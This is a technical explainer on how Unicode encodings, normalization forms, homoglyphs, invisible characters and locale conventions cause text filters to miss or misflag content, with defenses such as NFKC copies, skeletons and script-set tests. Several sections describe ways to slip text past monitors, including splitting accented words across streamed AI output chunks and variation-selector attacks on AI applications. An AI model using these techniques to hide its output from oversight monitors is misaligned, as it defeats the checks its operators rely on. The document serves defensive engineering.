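# How Unicode and locale conventions let text slip past safety monitors

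## How computers store, display and check text

A monitor is software that reads text and decides whether to allow it, flag it, block it or redact part of it. Mail services, comment sections and company chat tools have long used monitors to catch abuse, forbidden terms and leaked personal data. Services that offer an AI model often run them on both what the user types and what the model writes back. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for products that use a generative AI component without sufficiently checking its output against the intended security, content or privacy policy.

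A text that the monitor lets through goes to a downstream reader, which may be a person at a screen, a program that files an order, or an AI model that acts on an instruction. The monitor and the reader start from the same stored bytes, but each takes several steps to get from bytes to meaning, and their results can differ at any step.

### From bytes to glyphs

Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal (base-16) digits. An encoding form then turns code points into bytes. UTF-8, the usual form on the web, turns the four code points of "café" into five bytes.

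| Letter | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| c | U+0063 | 63 |
| a | U+0061 | 61 |
| f | U+0066 | 66 |
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 |

The unaccented letters take one byte each because UTF-8 keeps the values of ASCII, the American character code of the 1960s. Characters outside ASCII take two, three or four bytes. *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the standard's design, describes two further forms, UTF-16 and UTF-32, which express the same code points in units of 16 and 32 bits. Software can convert between all three without loss. A program can garble text if it assumes the wrong form or an encoding older than Unicode. For example, a program that reads the five bytes above as Latin-1, an older Western European encoding, produces "cafÃ©".

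The shape that a reader sees on the screen is a glyph, which comes from a font and not from the code point. A font may draw several characters as one glyph, such as a joined "f" and "i". One character may also have several glyphs. An Arabic letter changes shape with its position in the word, and the italic form of the Cyrillic letter п usually looks different in Russia than in Serbia. Unicode covers only characters and leaves glyphs to font makers. People read the glyphs while programs read the code points, and Unicode does not require different sequences of code points to look different.

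Unicode groups characters into scripts, such as Latin, Cyrillic and Han (the characters of Chinese origin), each used to write one or more languages. Languages that use the same script share code points, so the French, German and English "Y" are all U+0059. Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate code points, even when they look and sound the same.

The code points of "café" do not show whether the writer was using French or English. This hardly matters for a single noun, but it can matter a good deal for a price or a date. In those cases the program needs the locale, which is a language and region together with their conventions for numbers, dates, sorting and letter case. Plain text does not contain the locale, so the program has to take it from an account setting or a document label, or guess.

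### From code points to a decision

Suppose a newspaper wants an editor to see every reader comment that contains the word "café". The simplest tool is a pattern-based monitor, which compares text with fixed strings, word lists or regular expressions (formal descriptions of a pattern, such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits"). Here, the monitor searches each comment for the sequence U+0063, U+0061, U+0066, U+00E9 and flags the comment only if every number matches.

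A learned monitor works from examples or written instructions. It may be a classifier, a program trained on comments already sorted into groups, or a language model acting as judge. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and then produces a score or a verdict on the whole text. Because no single code point determines the result, a learned monitor may still judge text correctly after a change that defeats a word list, but it is harder to predict which changes will defeat the learned monitor.

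A comment then arrives from a device that stores "é" as two code points, a plain "e" (U+0065) and a combining acute accent (U+0301), which the screen draws over the preceding letter. The editor would see "café". The pattern-based monitor searches for U+00E9 and does not find it, so it lets the comment through. The commenter was not trying to evade the monitor, and neither the device nor the monitor has a bug in the ordinary sense.

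Computer security calls this an "interpretation conflict". MITRE's catalogue entry for it, *CWE-436*, describes a product that handles input differently from another product and then acts wrongly because of incorrect assumptions about the other's state. MITRE places the weakness mainly in firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that pass or stop traffic based on how the machines at either end are expected to behave. One of its examples comes from a 1998 paper by Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham, who showed that operating systems varied widely in their handling of unusual network packets, so an intrusion detector could receive every packet and still be unable to determine how the target machine would interpret them. In another example, an anti-virus product missed mail attachments whose headers mixed upper and lower case, although some mail programs still processed them. The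 entry belongs to a broader family that MITRE titles "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", a description that fits the newspaper's monitor well.

A parser is code that interprets input, and a parser differential occurs when two parsers interpret the same input differently. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* says these differentials are hard to find because it is difficult to separate a parser from the complex code around it and to prove that two parsers are equivalent. Momot, Bratus and colleagues argue that they result from avoidable weaknesses in how people develop software.

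A monitor fails when it interprets a text differently from the person or program that receives it, even if it follows the standard correctly. A monitor that treats the two spellings of "café" as one word suits an editor, who sees one word, but it may approve a duplicate entry in an old database that stores the spellings as two different names. A service that passes text to several recipients may therefore need to check it under more than one interpretation.

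### Three kinds of mismatch

The two spellings of "café" are the same text encoded differently. Unicode includes the ready-made "é" because earlier character sets had it, and the separate accent because no list of ready-made letters could cover every combination writers need. The standard defines the two spellings as equivalent and publishes the mapping between them, so software can convert both to one form before comparing them. This step is called normalization. This kind of mismatch is the easiest of the three to fix because the standard already specifies the conversion.

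Different text can also look the same. In most fonts, the Latin "o", the Cyrillic "о" and the Greek omicron look identical or nearly so. Unicode encodes them separately because they belong to three scripts and because many older encodings distinguished them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) prints the name "paypal" beside a copy in which Cyrillic letters replace the Latin "a", and the English word "scope" beside a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks just like it. Normalization correctly leaves such pairs unchanged, because a Cyrillic "о" is not a variant spelling of a Latin one. A pattern-based monitor compares code points, so it can miss a word that a person would recognize. Invisible characters cause the same problem because they add code points to a word without changing its appearance.

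In the remaining case, the monitor and the downstream reader have identical code points and glyphs but interpret them differently. An English reader takes "1,234 kg" to mean more than a tonne, while a French reader takes it to mean a little over one kilogram, because French uses a comma as the decimal mark. Unicode avoids encoding a character again for each use, so it has a single comma for both. A monitor that holds back parcels above 100 kg will stop this one under the English convention and pass it under the French. Cleaning or converting the characters cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the correct reading depends only on the locale.

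Paraphrase, slang and encryption also get text past monitors, but better handling of characters would not help with any of them. A commenter who writes "the coffee place on the corner" avoids the newspaper's search because its list is too narrow, although the monitor and the editor receive the same words. With slang, the monitor identifies the letters correctly but does not detect the meaning. Encrypted text is unreadable to anyone without the key, which the monitor does not have. Replacing letters with digits blurs the distinction slightly, since it is a kind of slang, but the Consortium's own lookalike data put the digit 1 and the small letter "l" in the same class.

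### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a harmful text that the monitor misses, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 80 of the harmful messages and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The operators learn that some of the harmful messages it missed contained lookalike letters, so they add a rule that flags every message containing a letter that looks like one in another script, unless the message is in plain English.

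| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 |
| After the new rule | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 |

The rule catches 15 more harmful messages but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra catch. Reviewers now have 590 flagged messages to read instead of 179, and only 16 per cent of them are harmful, down from 45 per cent. Raising the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent adds this many false alarms because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Operators of a learned monitor that gives each message a score face the same trade-off. If they lower the score at which it raises a flag, it misses fewer harmful messages but flags more harmless ones.

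These figures are invented, but the people who write the lookalike rules know the problem. The Unicode Consortium says its test for words with a double in another script is "likely to flag a large number of legitimate strings" in Latin or Cyrillic. The English word "circle", for example, has a Cyrillic double, and most people who type it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Such false alarms are also unevenly distributed. In the example above, they affect people who write Russian, Greek or another language whose letters resemble Latin ones, and a single average over all users would hide that.

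A monitor can sometimes miss less without raising more false alarms. If the newspaper converts every comment to one agreed form before it searches for "café", it finds the second spelling and flags only comments that the editor wanted to see. The conversion makes the monitor match text more as the editor would, whereas the blunt rule only makes it flag more comments.

### The Unicode documents and their status

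The base text is version 18.0 of the standard, dated 16 September 2026 (Unicode Consortium, *The Unicode Standard*, 2026), and its web version is authoritative. According to release notices that appear with the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), version 18.0 adds 13,007 characters, for a total of 172,808. It also tightens the rules for variation selectors, invisible characters that choose between forms of the character before them, partly because, the Consortium says, research has shown that they can be used to attack AI applications. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (2026) that software should display these selectors visibly wherever they appear out of place.

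*Unicode Security Mechanisms*, cited as Unicode Technical Standard 39 or UTS #39, deals with lookalike characters. The current version, 18.0.0, is dated 27 August 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) lists it among five technical standards that share the main standard's version number because their data files cover the same characters. It is a separate specification, so a product can conform to Unicode without following UTS #39. Its scope is narrower than a monitor's because it deals with identifiers, which are short strings, such as domain names and account names, that point to one particular thing. The Consortium states that keeping a character out of identifiers does not affect its use in general text, so a service that applies the identifier rules to whole messages goes beyond what the document recommends.

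Older guides often cite Unicode Technical Report 36, *Unicode Security Considerations*. According to the notice that now heads the report, nobody has maintained it since 2014 and no further update is planned. UTS #39, UTS #55 (on source code) and Annex 31 of the main standard (on identifiers) have superseded parts of it, and the Unicode Consortium warns that the report's recommendations may conflict with these documents or otherwise mislead. But the introduction to the 2026 edition of UTS #39 still tells readers to be familiar with the old report before they go on. It is sensible to read the report for background and to follow the newer documents where they differ from it.

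Conventions for numbers, dates and sorting come from CLDR, the Consortium's collection of locale data, which every major operating system and browser uses. Version 49 was released on 22 October 2026. Version 79 of ICU, a widely used software library that gives programmers both the new characters and the new locale data, followed five days later. Products adopt these releases at different speeds. A monitor that still runs on Unicode 17.0 treats a character new in 18.0 as an unassigned number, even if the downstream reader already displays it correctly.

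## Different encodings of the same text

Normalization converts both spellings of "café" to one form, which would have let the newspaper's monitor find the word. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), the annex to the standard that programmers usually cite as UAX #15, explains the procedure and the four forms it can produce. Whoever runs the monitor still has to choose a form and decide when to normalize, and a bad choice can hide text from the monitor or change what the text means.

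### Two kinds of equivalence

Unicode publishes decomposition mappings that replace one character with one or more others. A canonical mapping links two encodings of the same character that should always look and behave alike, such as the single character é and the letter e followed by a combining acute accent. A compatibility mapping links forms of the same underlying character that may look or behave differently, such as the superscript ⁵ and the ordinary 5.

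*Conformance*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's main standard, defines two kinds of equivalence between strings. Two strings are canonically equivalent if their full canonical decompositions are identical. To compute that decomposition, a program applies the canonical mappings until no character changes, then puts any accents in a standard order. Two strings are compatibility equivalent if they are identical after the program also applies the compatibility mappings. Canonically equivalent strings are therefore always compatibility equivalent, but compatibility equivalent strings are often not canonically equivalent.

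The program has to repeat the mappings because the result of one may have a mapping of its own. The angstrom sign (U+212B) maps to the letter Å (U+00C5), which maps to a plain A (U+0041) and a combining ring (U+030A), so all three spellings are equivalent. Other canonical mappings replace one character with another. The ohm sign becomes the Greek capital omega, the kelvin sign becomes the Latin K, and the Greek question mark, which looks like a semicolon, becomes a semicolon. Every normalization form replaces these characters.

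Unicode's equivalence rules are the same for every language. The letter ö is equivalent to "o" plus a combining diaeresis, even though Swedish treats ö as a separate letter and German sorts it with "oe". A monitor that should match "Müller" with "Mueller" needs a separate rule.

A program that claims not to change a text's interpretation may replace characters with their canonical equivalents, but not with their compatibility equivalents. The Unicode Consortium counts a compatibility replacement as a change in the text's meaning.

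### Decomposition, reordering and recomposition

Decomposition turns é from U+00E9 into U+0065 U+0301 and leaves the two-part spelling unchanged, so the two strings match. To get the compact form, the program then recomposes the pair into U+00E9.

A letter with two marks also needs the reordering step. A "d" with one dot above and one below has four possible spellings, because either dot can be part of a ready-made letter, or both dots can be separate and come in either order.

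| Stored spelling | After decomposition | After reordering | After recomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+1E0B U+0323 (ḋ, then dot below) | U+0064 U+0307 U+0323 | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+1E0D U+0307 |
| U+1E0D U+0307 (ḍ, then dot above) | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+1E0D U+0307 |
| U+0064 U+0307 U+0323 (d, dot above, dot below) | U+0064 U+0307 U+0323 | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+1E0D U+0307 |
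| U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 (d, dot below, dot above) | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+0064 U+0323 U+0307 | U+1E0D U+0307 |

Reordering uses the combining class, a number Unicode assigns to every character. Ordinary letters have class 0, most marks below a letter have class 220 and most marks above have class 230. The program swaps two neighbouring characters if both classes are above zero and the left one is higher. It repeats this until no such pair remains, which puts the dot below in front of the dot above.

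Two marks of the same class keep their order because it affects how the text looks. In an "e" with a macron and a grave accent, the mark that comes first sits closer to the letter, so the two orders look different, and Unicode doesn't treat them as equivalent.

To recompose the string, the program moves through it from left to right. It merges each character with the nearest preceding character of class 0 if Unicode has a ready-made equivalent for the pair and no mark between them has the same class as the later character. Here it merges "d" and the dot below into ḍ (U+1E0D). Unicode has no ready-made "d" with both dots, so the dot above stays separate.

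### The four forms

NFD applies canonical decomposition and reordering, and NFC then recomposes the result. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps but also use the compatibility mappings. The K stands for "compatibility", since C already stood for "composition".

| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
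| Full-width Ａ (U+FF21) | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+0041 | U+0041 |
| Superscript ⁵ (U+2075) | U+2075 | U+2075 | U+0035 | U+0035 |
| Long s with dot above, ẛ (U+1E9B) | U+1E9B | U+017F U+0307 | U+1E61 | U+0073 U+0307 |

Full-width letters are Latin letters drawn as wide as a Han character, for use in East Asian text. NFC and NFD don't change full-width letters, the ligature or the superscript, because none of the three has a canonical mapping. The last row shows one of only three characters in the standard whose four normalization forms all differ. NFKC never combines letters into a ligature, so "office" stays six separate letters.

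The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern. It describes NFD and NFKD as most useful for internal processing. Moe and Roald (2026), who built a tool that scores automatic transcriptions, also judge in *Stringalign* that NFC suits most research uses because it is compact and doesn't alter the text's appearance.

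ASCII-only text is the same in all four normalization forms, so an operator who tests a monitor only on plain English will not find out whether it normalizes text.

### Why comparing bytes fails

In UTF-8, the NFC spelling of "café" is the five bytes 63 61 66 C3 A9, and the NFD spelling is the six bytes 63 61 66 65 CC 81. A program that compares the two spellings byte by byte finds a difference at the fourth byte and treats them as different words.

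The mismatch can also produce a false positive. The NFD spelling of "café" begins with the bytes of the plain word "cafe", so a search for "cafe" matches the NFD spelling but not the NFC one. Whether a monitor that lists an unaccented word also flags the accented one may therefore depend on the device that sent the text.

Most older character sets encoded each accented letter as a single character, so text converted from them is already in NFC. But Apple's old HFS+ file system stored file names in a variant of NFD, and the Unicode Consortium notes that the macOS Finder still decomposes file names. A monitor that searches a list of attachments for a file name can therefore encounter both encodings of that name in ordinary use.

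The Unicode Consortium warns in its implementation guidelines that a "security watchdog module" can miss prohibited text written in an alternative form. The guidelines also describe a related problem in some earlier versions of the standard, whose looser UTF-8 rules left room for more than one byte sequence per code point. The Consortium has since tightened the rules, so each code point now has exactly one valid UTF-8 encoding. It can't remove the second spelling of é in the same way, because both spellings are valid text, so programs have to normalize the text instead.

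### Normalizing before checking

A monitor can still fail if it normalizes text only after checking it. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University covers this mistake in rule IDS01-J of its CERT coding standard for Java. The rule's example program is supposed to reject any input with angle brackets, because a browser may run whatever follows a "script" tag as code. The input has the word "script" between two small angle brackets, U+FE64 and U+FE65, which are compatibility variants of the ordinary ones.

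The faulty program searches for ordinary brackets, finds none and accepts the text. It then applies NFKC, which turns the small brackets into ordinary ones, creating the tag it was meant to refuse. The corrected program applies NFKC first and then searches for brackets. MITRE's catalogue lists the error as CWE-180, "Validate Before Canonicalize".

Checking text before it is normalized does harm only if something normalizes it afterwards. Browsers don't treat the small brackets as a tag, so without that later conversion there is nothing to exploit. One programmer commented under the rule that a simple web form "works fine without normalizer" and asked how the attack could occur. The reply suggested that the web server might have extra protection, but the browser's behavior is a simpler explanation. The operator of a monitor often can't tell whether something will normalize the text later.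 A database or a search index may do so on arrival, and the tokenizers of some language models do too.

Using NFC throughout reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A monitor that forbids semicolons but checks text before normalization will let through the Greek question mark, which all four normalization forms convert to a semicolon.

In the 2010 edition of its older report *Unicode Security Considerations*, the Unicode Consortium gave the same advice for identifiers, telling programmers to map characters before checking for prohibited ones, so that none could "sneak past". Its example was the Greek tonos, a free-standing accent. The 2003 rules for international domain names forbid spaces, but they normalize the tonos to a space and a combining acute accent. A program that checked for spaces before mapping would have let the tonos through.

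The 2010 edition also compared mapping with prohibition. Mapping is more convenient for users when they often type the variant characters, such as half-width katakana in Japanese. Prohibition may be better for characters that hardly anyone would type, such as circled katakana.

A larger system can normalize all text when it arrives, normalize it again at each component, or reject text that isn't in the chosen form. The Unicode Consortium points out that checking whether text is already in a given form is much faster than converting it, so a program can check everything and convert only what fails. Rejection may suit a protocol between machines, but in a comment section it would shut out people whose devices send accents as separate characters.

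Even then, the monitor and the downstream reader must get the same result from normalization. The standard has guaranteed this across versions since Unicode 4.1, but only for characters that both versions include. Software lacks the decomposition rules for characters newer than its own Unicode data. Unicode 16.0 also added characters in three scripts, including Kirat Rai, that combine in ways no earlier characters did. The Unicode Consortium warns that normalizers with speed shortcuts may handle these characters incorrectly, and it publishes a test file for finding such errors.

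### Case folding

The editor who wants to see "café" presumably wants "CAFÉ" as well. Many programs convert both the text and the word list to lower case before comparing them, which works for most English words but not for every language. The German word "heiß" (hot) becomes "HEISS" in capitals, and converting that back to lower case gives "heiss", which doesn't match "heiß".

Default case folding is Unicode's mapping for this kind of comparison. It maps ß to "ss", so both spellings become "heiss". Greek small sigma has a separate form for the ends of words, and folding maps both small forms and the capital to the same letter. Folding usually produces lower case, but Cherokee letters fold to capitals because Unicode encoded the capitals years before the small letters and had promised to keep existing foldings stable.

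Case folding ignores context and language, apart from an optional variant for Turkish and related languages. It also discards information about capitalization. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's guidelines, "Marco di Silva" folds to "marco di silva", which no longer shows which parts of the name had capitals. Programs therefore usually keep the original and store a folded copy for comparison.

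Folding and normalization can interfere with each other. The Unicode symbol ㎒ (U+3392) packs the abbreviation for megahertz into a single character. Folding does nothing to it, because the symbol has no upper or lower case. NFKC then expands it to "MHz", which has two capitals. A monitor that folds first and normalizes second ends up with "MHz" and misses the entry "mhz" in its list. The standard's full procedure for matching without regard to case or compatibility differences therefore folds twice:

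NFKD(toCasefold(NFKD(toCasefold(NFD(X)))))

Here X is the original string and toCasefold is default case folding. The program puts both strings through the formula and compares the results.

A mapping called NFKC_Casefold performs most of these steps in one pass. It replaces each character with its folded compatibility equivalent and deletes default-ignorable characters, which are normally invisible. The program then converts the result to NFC. Suppose a comment contains "ＣＡＦ" in full-width capitals, followed by an ordinary "E" and a combining acute accent. The mapping produces "caf", then "e" and the accent, and the conversion to NFC joins those two into "é". The result has the same four code points as the entry on the monitor's list.

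The Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for identifiers. Whole messages are a harder case, because some languages need certain invisible characters for correct spelling.

### Is NFKC enough?

The SEI says that NFKC is "frequently" the most suitable form for checking input; an earlier version of the rule omitted "frequently". NFKC is attractive because a single conversion handles full-width letters, ligatures, circled letters and the styled alphabets of mathematics, and because two correct programs with the same Unicode data will always produce the same result. The Unicode Consortium's guidelines recommend it as the starting point for personal and network identifiers, partly because it covers the large majority of compatibility variants.

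In general text, though, NFKC can change the meaning. It turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, and it turns "3¼" into "31⁄4", which looks like thirty-one quarters. UAX #15 warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to case conversion, which helps identify the core of a text but isn't always appropriate.

NFKC can even cause a miss. Suppose a monitor redacts phone numbers by looking for three digits, a hyphen and exactly four digits. A document contains "555-0123⁴", where the raised 4 refers to a footnote. NFKC changes this to "555-01234", which has five digits after the hyphen, so the pattern no longer matches.

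NFKC also leaves some lookalike characters distinct, such as the Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Latin "a". The Unicode Consortium's separate table of lookalikes pairs these two letters, but paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* reports that 31 of the table's entries conflict with NFKC. Lookalikes within a single script can also stay distinct. The Danish letter ø has no decomposition, so it never matches an "o" with a combining slash, although the Consortium lists the pair among strings that look identical or nearly identical in most browsers.

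These gaps are permanent. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that, for historical reasons, some characters never received a compatibility mapping they might have been given. Its stability policy forbids adding one now because that would change text that is already normalized.

A monitor should apply NFKC to a temporary copy of the text. The Unicode Consortium describes such "transient remapping" as very useful for loose matching. The monitor can search the copy for words and the original for patterns that depend on digits or punctuation, then pass on the original or its NFC form. The reader still sees 2⁵ rather than 25, and the monitor can match the full-width "ＣＡＦÉ" to its word list.

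A monitor that redacts text has to match positions in the normalized copy to positions in the original, because the copy may be longer. The worst case is U+FDFA, an Arabic phrase encoded as a single character, which NFKC expands to 18 characters. If it occurs once near the start of a message, everything after it moves 17 places later in the copy. A monitor that applied those positions to the original would black out the wrong words.

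### Joining normalized strings

Joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string. The word "cafe" is in NFC, and so is a combining acute accent on its own. Joined, they spell "café" with a separate accent, which is not in NFC because NFC combines the "e" and the accent into one character.

The same thing happens in NFD, although nothing merges there. If one string ends in an "a" with a circumflex and the next begins with a combining dot below, the dot has to move in front of the circumflex. In NFC, a Korean consonant at the end of one string and a vowel at the start of the next may have to combine into a syllable. Cutting a normalized string doesn't cause this problem, because any piece of it is itself normalized.

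This affects services that show an AI model's answer as the model writes it. If such a service normalizes and checks each piece separately, one piece may end with "cafe" and the next may start with the accent. The monitor finds "café" in neither piece, but the user sees the complete word. The same can happen when a program checks pieces of text separately before inserting them into a template, or checks two form fields separately before combining them.

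The repair takes little computation because only the characters around the join can change. The program usually needs to renormalize only from the last full letter before the join up to the first full letter after it. A monitor that reads a stream can hold back the last letter of each piece, with any marks on it, until the next piece arrives.

In principle that wait has no limit, since Unicode allows any number of marks on one character. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts, a dot below and a digit 3. The dot belongs directly after the 2, so the program has to read 10,003 characters before it can output the result. For systems that can't wait, UAX #15 defines a Stream-Safe Text Format, which allows at most 30 such marks in a row and breaks up longer runs with an invisible character, U+034F. The altered text is no longer canonically equivalent to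 the original, but ordinary writing never comes near the limit.

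## Lookalike characters and mixed scripts

If a comment spells "café" with a Cyrillic "а", all four normalization forms leave that letter unchanged, so the newspaper's monitor still misses the word. To find such words, a monitor needs data on which characters look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes that data with UTS #39, along with tests for text that mixes scripts. It designed both for short names, and much of the design reflects the history of domain names.

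### Spoofed domain names

Domain names once consisted only of ASCII letters, digits and hyphens. Around 2001, standards bodies were preparing to admit other alphabets, which would let a Russian newspaper have a Russian address. In a February 2002 column, *The Homograph Attack*, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned that the change would also let people register lookalikes of existing names. They demonstrated this by legally registering a variant of microsoft.com with Russian letters in place of some Latin ones. They suggested that browsers could highlight names that mix alphabets within a word, or use a table of identical-looking letters to check whether a name resembles an existing one. UTS #39 contains versions of both ideas.

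Browsers added support for international names over the next three years. Johanson (2005) then showed at a hacker conference that several of them displayed a version of the name paypal.com containing one Cyrillic letter as if it were the real address. Opera replied that it believed its implementation of international names was correct and that it would make no changes. Mozilla let users switch the feature off. Opera may well have been right about its software, since the browser drew each character properly and the user misread the name.

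Browsers later began to show many mixed-script domain names in a raw ASCII encoding that starts with "xn--", which few people would mistake for a familiar address. In 2017 a researcher named Zheng got around that rule with a name that looked almost exactly like apple.com but contained only Cyrillic letters, so browsers found no mixed scripts. Chrome tightened its rules soon afterwards.

### Computing a skeleton

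Confusables are different characters or strings that look the same or nearly the same. The Unicode Consortium's main data file for confusables, confusables.txt, gives each listed character a prototype, a sequence of one or more representative characters. The prototype of the Cyrillic с (U+0441) is the Latin "c", and the prototype of the ligature œ is "o" followed by "e". A character that the file doesn't list is its own prototype.

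A program uses these prototypes to compute a skeleton, an internal string that comes out the same for any two confusable texts:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Suppose a comment contains "café" with a Cyrillic "а" and, after the "f", a zero-width joiner, which is invisible.

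| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Stored text | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+200D U+00E9 |
| After NFD | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+200D U+0065 U+0301 |
| After deletion | U+0063 U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| After replacement | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| After the second NFD | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |

The ordinary word "café" has the same skeleton, so the two match. The second NFD changes nothing here, but is needed when a prototype adds marks that NFD would reorder. A monitor can compute the skeletons of its listed words once, then compare them with the skeleton of each word in a comment.

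Text with Hebrew or Arabic letters needs an earlier step, because computers store it in reading order but display it from right to left. The program puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen and flips mirrored symbols such as "<" and ">". In the Consortium's example, one string stores a Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign and a Hebrew letter. Another stores a Greek capital alpha, the same Hebrew letter, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. The two look alike in a left-to-right paragraph but not in a right-to-left one. If the paragraph's direction is unknown, the standard test uses left to right, which lets a program skip the reordering for any text without right-to-left letters.

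### Script sets

A skeleton is useful only if the monitor has another string to compare it with. The script test works on a single string and checks whether all its characters could belong to one writing system.

Unicode records which scripts each character belongs to. Digits and most punctuation have the value Common, and combining accents usually have the value Inherited. The test treats both as belonging to every script. It also adds entries for writing systems that combine scripts. Han, Hiragana and Katakana characters, for example, all get the entry "Japanese". The result is the character's augmented script set, A(c). The resolved script set of a string X, with characters c₁ to cₙ, is the intersection of those sets:

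R(X) = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

A string X is mixed-script if R(X), the intersection of its characters' script sets, is empty, and single-script otherwise. The Japanese string "ねガ" has one Hiragana character, with the script set {Hiragana, Japanese}, and one Katakana character, with the script set {Katakana, Japanese}. The intersection is {Japanese}, so the string is single-script.

The Unicode Consortium illustrates the test with six versions of the word "Circle".

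| Version of "Circle" | Resolved script set | Single-script? |
|---|---|---|
| Six Latin letters | Latin, Traditional Han with Latin | Yes |
| Six Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | Yes |
| Cyrillic С, с and е with Latin i, r and l | Empty | No |
| Latin letters with the digit 1 for "l" | Latin, Traditional Han with Latin | Yes |
| Latin C with five mathematical letters | Latin, Traditional Han with Latin | Yes |
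| Six mathematical letters | All scripts | Yes |

The plain word has two entries because Latin letters also get an entry for Chinese text that includes Latin. "Single-script" therefore means that the characters share at least one entry.

The all-Cyrillic version passes because every letter in it is Cyrillic, as in Zheng's domain name. The mathematical letters come from a sans-serif alphabet meant for formulas. Unicode classes them as Common, so they restrict the intersection no more than a comma would. If a monitor applies NFKC first, they become plain Latin letters.

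All five altered versions have the same skeleton as the plain word, so a monitor that lists "Circle" and compares skeletons would find them all. The script test finds only the version that mixes Latin and Cyrillic.

### Single-script, mixed-script and whole-script confusables

The Unicode Consortium uses script sets to sort pairs of confusable strings into classes. A confusable pair is single-script if the two strings' resolved script sets have at least one entry in common. The Consortium's example is "ljeto", the Croatian word for "summer", which can be written with five separate letters or with the single character ǉ (U+01C9) in place of "l" and "j". Both versions are in Latin script. NFKC splits ǉ into two letters, so a monitor that applies NFKC already matches the pair.

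Two lookalike strings are mixed-script confusables if their resolved script sets share no script. The set for the plain word "paypal" contains Latin, but the set for the copy with two Cyrillic letters is empty, so the two sets have no script in common.

Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string is written in a single script. The Latin "scope" and its Cyrillic lookalike "ѕсоре" are an example. A program can check whether a string has a whole-script confusable without knowing what the string might imitate. In principle, it considers every string with the same skeleton, discards those that share a script with the original, and looks for a single-script string among the rest.

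Because this test flags harmless words such as "circle", the Unicode Consortium suggests also checking the context. The Latin word fits naturally in circle.com, as does its Cyrillic lookalike under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain. A mismatch between the word's script and the ending's script might deserve a warning, though some legitimate addresses use different scripts before and after the dot.

### Restriction levels

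UTS #39 also defines six restriction levels, which let a service decide how much script mixing to accept in a name. A name gets the strictest level whose conditions it meets.

| Level | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | circle |
| 2. Single Script | Any single-script string | The all-Cyrillic copy of "scope" |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Also Latin with the scripts of Japanese or Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo (a phonetic script for Chinese) | A Japanese name with Latin letters |
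| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin with one other script in widespread modern use, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Devanagari, the script of Hindi |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Also characters outside the service's permitted set | Mathematical letters, if the service excludes them |

The copy of "paypal" with Cyrillic letters is at level 5, so a service that accepts only levels up to 4 would reject it. The all-Cyrillic "scope" is at level 2 and would pass.

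The mathematical "Circle" is at level 6 if the service uses the permitted set that the Consortium recommends, and at level 2 if the service has no permitted set. The recommended set leaves out every character that NFKC would change, including the mathematical letters. A programmer who copies the script test but leaves out the permitted set therefore loses a large part of the protection.

### Fonts

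Whether two characters look alike depends on the font, but confusables.txt has one table for all fonts. The Unicode Consortium compiled it from several sources, including lists from native speakers and programs that searched fonts for identical glyphs. The Consortium removed pairs that were always distinct at common sizes, so the table can include pairs that are confusing only in some fonts.

Two recent projects measured how similar lookalike characters appear by drawing them and comparing the images. *Your font choice is a security decision*, by paultendo, used a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The Greek rho and the Latin "p" scored 0.91 in Arial but 0.49 in Courier New. A high-risk threshold of 0.7 cut a general table of 1,397 pairs to 239 for Arial and 47 for Trebuchet MS. The font-specific tables cover only fonts on macOS, and a pair may be missing because the data is sparse,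 so its absence doesn't show that it is safe.

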